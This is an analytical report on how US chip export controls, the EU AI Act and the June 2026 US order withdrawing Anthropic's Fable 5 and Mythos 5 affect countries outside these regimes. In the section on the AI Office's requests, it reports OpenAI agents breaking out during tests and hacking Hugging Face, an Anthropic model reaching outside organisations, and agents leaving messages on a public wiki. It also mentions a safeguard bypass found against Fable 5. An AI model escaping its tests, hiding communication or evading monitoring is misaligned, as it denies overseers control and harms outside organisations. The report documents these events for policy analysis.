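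American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking. BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. If a customer gives an address in Singapore, the data centre must still find out whether the customer's ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

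The control still applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. A seller also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server. American export rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but BIS does not allow that exception here.

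BIS reviews these applications case by case, so a data centre may still get permission to serve a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already providing a significant amount of computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A data centre that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which matters if it expects to replace or add chips.

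BIS has also suggested that some earlier arrangements of this kind were already unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions significant but contestable. In May 2026, BIS had taken a softer approach to chips that data centres might have received without a required licence, letting operators keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026).

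BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as training an advanced model. BIS is considering risk to the United States, so any harm a recommender system might do to its users in Brazil or Indonesia has no bearing on whether it qualifies. The exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next.

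### How much computing power needs a licence

BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Under this control, a data centre does not need a licence to rent 700 H100s (11,060,000 TPP) to a Chinese company, but it does need one to rent out 800 (12,640,000 TPP).

The limit allows fewer chips if they are faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 of them. Because the limit is set in TPP rather than in number of chips, the permitted computing power stays the same as chips improve.

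Data centres that share work over a network count together. If a company provides 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another, and the two operate as a unified whole, the total is 800. Only the computing power that covered customers can use counts towards the limit, so a huge data centre can serve many other customers without reaching it. But when customers share a pool of machines, it may be difficult to tell which chips serve which customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

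The linking rule may leave a way round the limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres without exceeding 12,000,000 TPP at any of them. Training one large model across all three would require a connection between them, which could make them linked, but running a separate project at each would not require one. The limit may therefore restrict many smaller tasks less than it restricts a single large training run.

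Without a licence, a Chinese company with computing power just below the 12,000,000 TPP limit could train a model using 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for stricter duties. This would take between about six months and a year, while a competitor with ten times as many chips could finish in weeks. At 16 bits per operation, the limit equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. Training runs use only part of a chip's maximum speed. At an assumed 40%, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and finish in about 386 days. Using 8-bit operations could roughly halve that time.

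This estimate suggests that the limit slows the development of large models but does not prevent it. TPP also measures speed rather than total work, so a customer who rents 700 chips for a day has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year.

The table applies the rules to some hypothetical transactions.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for its data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
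| An American cloud company buys H100s for its data centre in Malaysia, to serve Malaysian customers | No | The American exception, if the seller reports the sale |
| The same American company buys them to rent 800 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | More than 12,000,000 TPP for a Chinese company |
| It buys them to rent 700 to that developer | No | Less than 12,000,000 TPP |
| It buys them to rent 800 to a Chinese online shop for recommending products | No | The exemption for recommender systems |
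| A French company buys H100s to serve French customers | No | No listed country or covered customer |
| The French subsidiary of a Chinese company buys H100s | Yes | The parent company's headquarters |

### Pressure on governments and chip designers

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports from such a country, requiring new licences for chips going there or lowering the country's status in the American export control system. It can put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

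The threat gives an excluded state a reason to enforce a rule it did not write. Even if its companies broke no local law by renting chips to a Chinese customer, the government could face trade penalties for doing nothing. Import restrictions, if imposed, could also affect exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

The rule also makes it harder to replace American chips with new designs. When a factory makes an advanced processor for another company, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves the factory fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Those countries now appear to include the five countries as well as China. A designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get a chip made in Taiwan, even one not meant for AI.

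The reach of American law over chip factories abroad affects how long American leverage lasts. An excluded state that dislikes the licence conditions could support a local chip designer, but the designer would probably need a factory covered by American law. To escape the controls completely, the state would have to replace the design software and manufacturing equipment as well as the chip.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

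The US government had tried to learn more about foreign cloud customers before it restricted the chips that serve them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

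The proposal differed from the chip rules because it concerned what a customer was building. The government would have learned that a potentially dangerous model was in development, but the customer would not have had to test the model or make it safer. The checks that BIS has since introduced through chip sales mainly concern who the customer is.

The most detailed of these checks are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on selling certain chips to China. Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming denial. The buyer in China must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight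 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must also limit its cloud services, including those for training and running AI models, to prevent unauthorised access.

The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory checks the chips' speed and memory against the description in the licence application, but does not test any AI model. The check is meant to ensure that the chips are no more powerful than BIS has agreed to allow.

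Under the January rule, a data centre in China could get case-by-case review for H200 chips from the United States, while a Chinese company's data centre in a third country still faced a presumption of denial. It is hard to explain why the same company should have better prospects at home than abroad if BIS was ranking buyers only by how dangerous their AI projects were. The rule is easier to understand as a decision about trade with China, combined with a wish to keep control over chips elsewhere.

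The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close what Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) calls the "cloud GPU rental loophole" (GPUs are the chips used for most AI). A House vote does not by itself change the law. In November, BIS relied instead on its authority under a 2018 export control law to regulate the chips behind the cloud service.

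These chip rules place no general duty on cloud companies to identify every foreign customer. The checks they must make depend on where their chips come from, where their data centres are and how much computing power each group of customers receives. A company renting a few chips to a Brazilian university has little to check, but one renting hundreds to a new company in Singapore needs to know who owns that customer. To use the recommender exemption, it also needs to know what the customer is doing.

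### Access to chips and the safety of models

The rules control access to chips and cloud computing. They require customer screening, monthly reports, security measures and laboratory tests of chips, all to keep chips away from certain users. None of the conditions described here sets a level of AI risk, or requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or show that its safeguards work. The US government did act against particular models in June 2026, when an order led Anthropic to withdraw two of them, but that order was separate from the general rules on chips.

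Limiting computing power is arguably itself a way of limiting AI risk. BIS justifies the November rule by citing what advanced models might do, including helping with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The most capable models generally need a lot of computing power to train. If the rule stops a hostile government from building such a model, people in Malaysia and Brazil may be safer too.

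The rules can arguably affect the level of risk, but they do not set one. The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies only to customers from certain countries. An American company can use a hundred times that much computing power in Malaysia without a licence under this rule, whatever model it trains and however few precautions it takes. A Malaysian company needs a licence even for a few listed chips for medical research. A rule meant to limit the danger from AI in general would have to consider the model and its safeguards, whoever owned the data centre.

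BIS says the January rule on China is also meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The rule caps shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. This limits China's computing power relative to America's but sets no fixed total, so if American purchases doubled, the number of chips that could go to China would also double, and both countries could train more powerful models.

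The controls address only part of the danger to an excluded state. They may reduce the chance that a rival of the United States misuses a very capable model, but they do little to prevent accidents with American models, misuse by an approved customer or the release of open weights. They may also leave local companies with less computing power for safety research and defences.

BIS already uses this licensing system to make some sellers provide an independent laboratory's report on their chips and a promise that the buyer will control remote access. It could in principle also require the buyer to have its most capable models tested before release. American law would require a national security or foreign policy justification for this condition, and the risk of AI-assisted weapons might provide one. The excluded state's chips would then come with a safety rule, but American officials would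 still decide what counted as safe enough.

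## What the EU AI Act requires of developers outside the EU

Under the American chip rules, a developer with lawfully bought hardware can train any model. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates models rather than chip ownership. A developer that wants to offer a very capable model in the EU must test it, protect it from theft and control its risks, wherever the developer is based. Whether these duties also set a level of risk depends on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

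### How a foreign company comes under the Act

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built with one, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 2 of the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model or a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their AI system's output in the EU.

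The Act applies to a company outside the EU if the output of its AI system is used in the EU. For example, a recruitment agency in São Paulo comes under the Act if it uses an AI system to rank applicants for a factory in Germany and the factory relies on the ranking. This is true even if the agency sells no software in Europe and its computers are in Brazil. The rule on output refers only to AI systems. A Brazilian company that develops a general-purpose model comes under the Act when it makes the model available in the EU.

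A developer that publishes its model's weights for Europeans to download can have duties under the Act even if it earns nothing in Europe. The definitions in the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) cover companies that supply a model "free of charge", and a model is on the market as soon as a company first makes it available in the EU.

American export law can still apply to a chip when no party to its sale is American. The AI Act, by contrast, applies only where there is some connection to the EU. A developer whose model and its output stay in Brazil has no obligations under the Act, and the model's Brazilian users get no protection from it.

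### The 10^25 threshold for a Brazilian developer

The European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* classifies a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

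A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) and each token (a short piece of text). If an invented Brazilian developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

This exceeds the threshold by 20%, so the presumption applies. If the same model had been trained on about 8.3 trillion tokens, it would have fallen just below the threshold. The smaller training run would probably produce a model almost as capable and dangerous, which is why Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only to decide which models need a closer look. The Act partly allows for this, because the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can place a model in the class even if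 it is below the threshold.

The developer has to notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold and have a representative in the EU. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, now expects companies to have appointed one. Since November 2026 the developer has also needed an American licence to import the chips. Two foreign authorities therefore set conditions for its project, and Brazil had no vote on those conditions.

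### The duties for the most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

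The Act states these duties in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The Code is a voluntary document, written by independent experts, that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company that signs it must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process.

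The analysis includes tests of the model's capabilities and open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders must normally also take part in testing before release. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exceptions, one for a model that is similarly safe to one already shown to comply and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

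The company names the kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, including its own staff, and protects the model's weights against them. It doesn't have to do this if the weights of a more capable model are already public, presumably because a thief could download that model instead.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to report after learning of its involvement |
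|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The company must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the developer is the first to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin.

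Suppose the Brazilian developer defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model helps users exploit known weaknesses in software, a tier 2 model finds new weaknesses, and a tier 3 model carries out a whole attack alone. Tests put the developer's model in tier 2. The developer decides this is acceptable as long as it monitors its customers, and releases the model to everyone. A competitor with an equally capable model might offer it only to security companies it has vetted. Both developers could comply with the Code if they justified their decisions, although the Brazilian model would probably expose the public to more risk.

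Neither company would have to give a figure like the ones aviation regulators use. Both must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but Samwald and colleagues allow a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer can therefore follow the procedure without anyone stating the yearly chance of disaster it has accepted.

The developer must show the AI Office its reasoning in a report on the model, normally submitted by the time of release. The report includes a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Officials could object that the tests were too easy, that the safety margin was too small, or that users could bypass the safeguards. The developer cannot answer simply that it followed the Code, because adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of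 compliance with the Act.

An objection of this kind is harder to prove than a breach of a numerical limit. An aviation regulator can compare a failure rate with the permitted rate, but the AI Office has to show that a justification is inadequate. The Code often measures adequacy by the state of the art. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best, so the companies under supervision help set the standard they are judged by. Comparing companies will reveal one that is unusually careless, but it won't help if all of them accept too much risk.

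The EU may also receive less information than it asks for. A signatory can redact its report if national security laws that apply to it require this, so an American security law could in principle keep the AI Office from seeing some of the evidence about an American model.

The Code is meant to protect people from harmful effects of AI "in the Union". Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons also protects Brazilians, because an outbreak can cross borders. But the AI Office would have much less reason to object if a developer overlooked a danger specific to people outside the EU, such as the local-language mobile money scam that the UN panel described. The developer must disclose whether governments influence its decision to release a model, but these provisions do not require it to consult the governments of the countries where people will use the model.

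### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

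The Act still binds companies that have not signed the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must show compliance in some other way. They also give up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta, for example, would still have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model that met the threshold, but it has not promised to use the Code's tiers, safety margins or reporting deadlines.

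This matters more for developers that publish their weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek often do. The Act applies to their free models in Europe, but people elsewhere can download the same files. Nobody can recall published weights, so almost all the protection anyone gets comes from what the company does before release.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers article by article:

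| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or have someone else test it, and demand access for this |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

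The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a Brazilian developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission's powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and it can fine a company simply for refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company for a misleading answer. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A foreign developer may therefore negotiate some of the rules it must follow, while its government has no formal role in the talks.

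The unit that uses these powers had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

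With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This weakness is likely to matter most for the decision on acceptable risk, because an official who doubts a company's conclusion has to repeat difficult tests, or find someone who can, before disputing it.

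### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

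Over the summer, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out during tests and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki to leave messages, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report about it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

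In October the Commission sent formal requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. By late November the office had asked for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

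In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law applies that broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed in the Code to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This gives the broader reading some support, although the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

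Whether the exemption applies matters for excluded states because an escaped agent can attack a company in any country, even if its developer hasn't sold the model to anyone. If the exemption applies, the EU has much less control over this danger than over the risks of a finished product. If it does not, a European regulator can influence how companies run experiments in California, which may make people in Brazil safer.

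### Bans and postponed rules

The EU decided for itself that some uses of AI are unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban on the ninth, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026.

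Even that ban depends partly on the company's precautions. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them, if the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The developer of a general image generator can therefore comply by adding good safeguards, even if they do not stop every user.

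High-risk systems are the category below prohibited practices and include tools for hiring, exams and credit scoring. The same regulation postponed most of the rules for them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The agency in São Paulo therefore has another year before the high-risk rules apply to its ranking of applicants. The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

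### A procedure or a level of risk

For catastrophic risks, the EU mainly requires developers outside its borders to follow a procedure. They must look for certain risks, test for them, justify going ahead and report what goes wrong, but each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. The Act's bans come closer to setting a risk level, since the EU has decided not to tolerate certain uses. But the bans cover particular practices and don't limit how likely a developer may make a large-scale disaster.

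Enforcement could turn the procedure into a risk level. If the AI Office ordered the Brazilian developer to restrict its tier 2 model to vetted customers, other companies would learn that a general release of such a model was unacceptable in Europe. A series of such decisions could set a limit that is not in the legislation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may already point to the norms that will shape global expectations. But the AI Office had issued no public order of this kind by early December 2026, and the formal investigations the Commission was preparing concerned incidents during testing rather than a company's choice of limit.

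Even a strict EU decision might not lower the risk elsewhere, because the developer could withdraw the model from Europe and keep selling it unchanged in Brazil if that were cheaper than changing it.

People outside the EU also get less information about the risks than the AI Office does. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A Brazilian regulator judging whether a foreign developer had accepted too much risk would normally have to rely on such a summary or ask the company for more.

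## The June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models worldwide

The chip rules and the AI Act apply to classes of goods and companies. In June 2026 the US government instead used export law against two named models, and within hours nobody in any country could use them. Until then, the models' developer had decided who abroad could use them.

### Access on a company's terms

In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, when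 the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Anthropic chose the new members based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, and required each to meet Anthropic's security conditions. The Financial Times, cited by Information Age, reported that organisations in India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries would get access. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reported that Canada's government already had access.

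The EU had to negotiate for access. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for it, and a spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said Anthropic had offered access but "the conditions are still being agreed", according to The Next Web. The two sides had not settled how much access the company would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. So a private company was deciding which foreign authorities could examine a model that attackers might one day use against them. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls such firms "de facto gatekeepers" and points out that their commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest.

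On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model at this level. After thousands of hours of testing with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, it now considered Fable 5's safeguards sufficient, and people abroad were relying on that judgement.

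### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence to supply either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In American export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in California on a temporary visa, even if she worked for Anthropic.

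American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the new model. Business customers made checking nationality harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model automatically, so a foreign employee can use it without logging in. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening.

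Its less powerful models stayed available. Techzine reported that some Glasswing partners also kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, but that ENISA learned it could no longer have access.

Lutnick may have intended the worldwide shutdown. According to a post by a Wall Street Journal reporter, reproduced on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the company could not keep the model available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, he knew that the ban would also cut off Americans.

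### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export something it could otherwise export without one. The Commerce Department had often used such notices to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

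Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would enable. The second lets an agency impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

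On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the law to require. They also asked what evidence he had relied on and what would persuade him to lift the order (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

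The more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export at all. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling.

The first is the model's weights. They are the clearest case of a controllable technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them and leave ordinary users alone. (The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which never took effect, would not have settled the question of ordinary use either.)

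The government could instead control the model's answers. An answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such item.

In practice, the order restricted access to the running model. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. For foreigners inside the United States, the law also requires a "release" of technology for those rules to apply. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

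The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of recovering source code.

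Rozenshtein nonetheless considers the legal framework plausible, though he notes that the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. In its November chip rule, BIS avoided the question by controlling hardware instead.

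### The reasons given and suspected

Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials. The officials had reason to take the warning seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Amodei refused. He said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for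 such evaluations.

Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the most advanced result in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that no developer can currently make safeguards that nobody can bypass. It said that recalling models over one narrow gap would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard were applied across the industry.

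That conclusion follows only if the government would treat every model alike, and an administration official told Axios that it would not. The official said that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. On this view, a gap in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this, because it covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and officials could reasonably worry about what someone could obtain through the next gap.

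The disagreement is then about how likely someone was to find a way to unlock a broad range of Fable 5's cyber abilities, and how quickly Anthropic would notice. No tester had found one by the time of the order. Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch the attacks. It therefore argued that the model should stay available because the remaining risk was acceptable, and the government disagreed.

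Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already exploited the weakness, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Some critics suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused terms that could have allowed the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, though Sacks denied that it was connected to that dispute. Others, including a security researcher cited in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was.

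The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that punishment doesn't fully explain the order. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. But the government made that request before a public launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after one, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the earlier dispute made officials harsher toward Anthropic.

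### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own could also use it. He had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the order.

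Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The table shows who could use them at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of partners chosen by Anthropic |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved American organisations |
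| 1 July | The general public, with a new safeguard | Approved American organisations |
| 10 September | The general public | ENISA also confirmed to have access |

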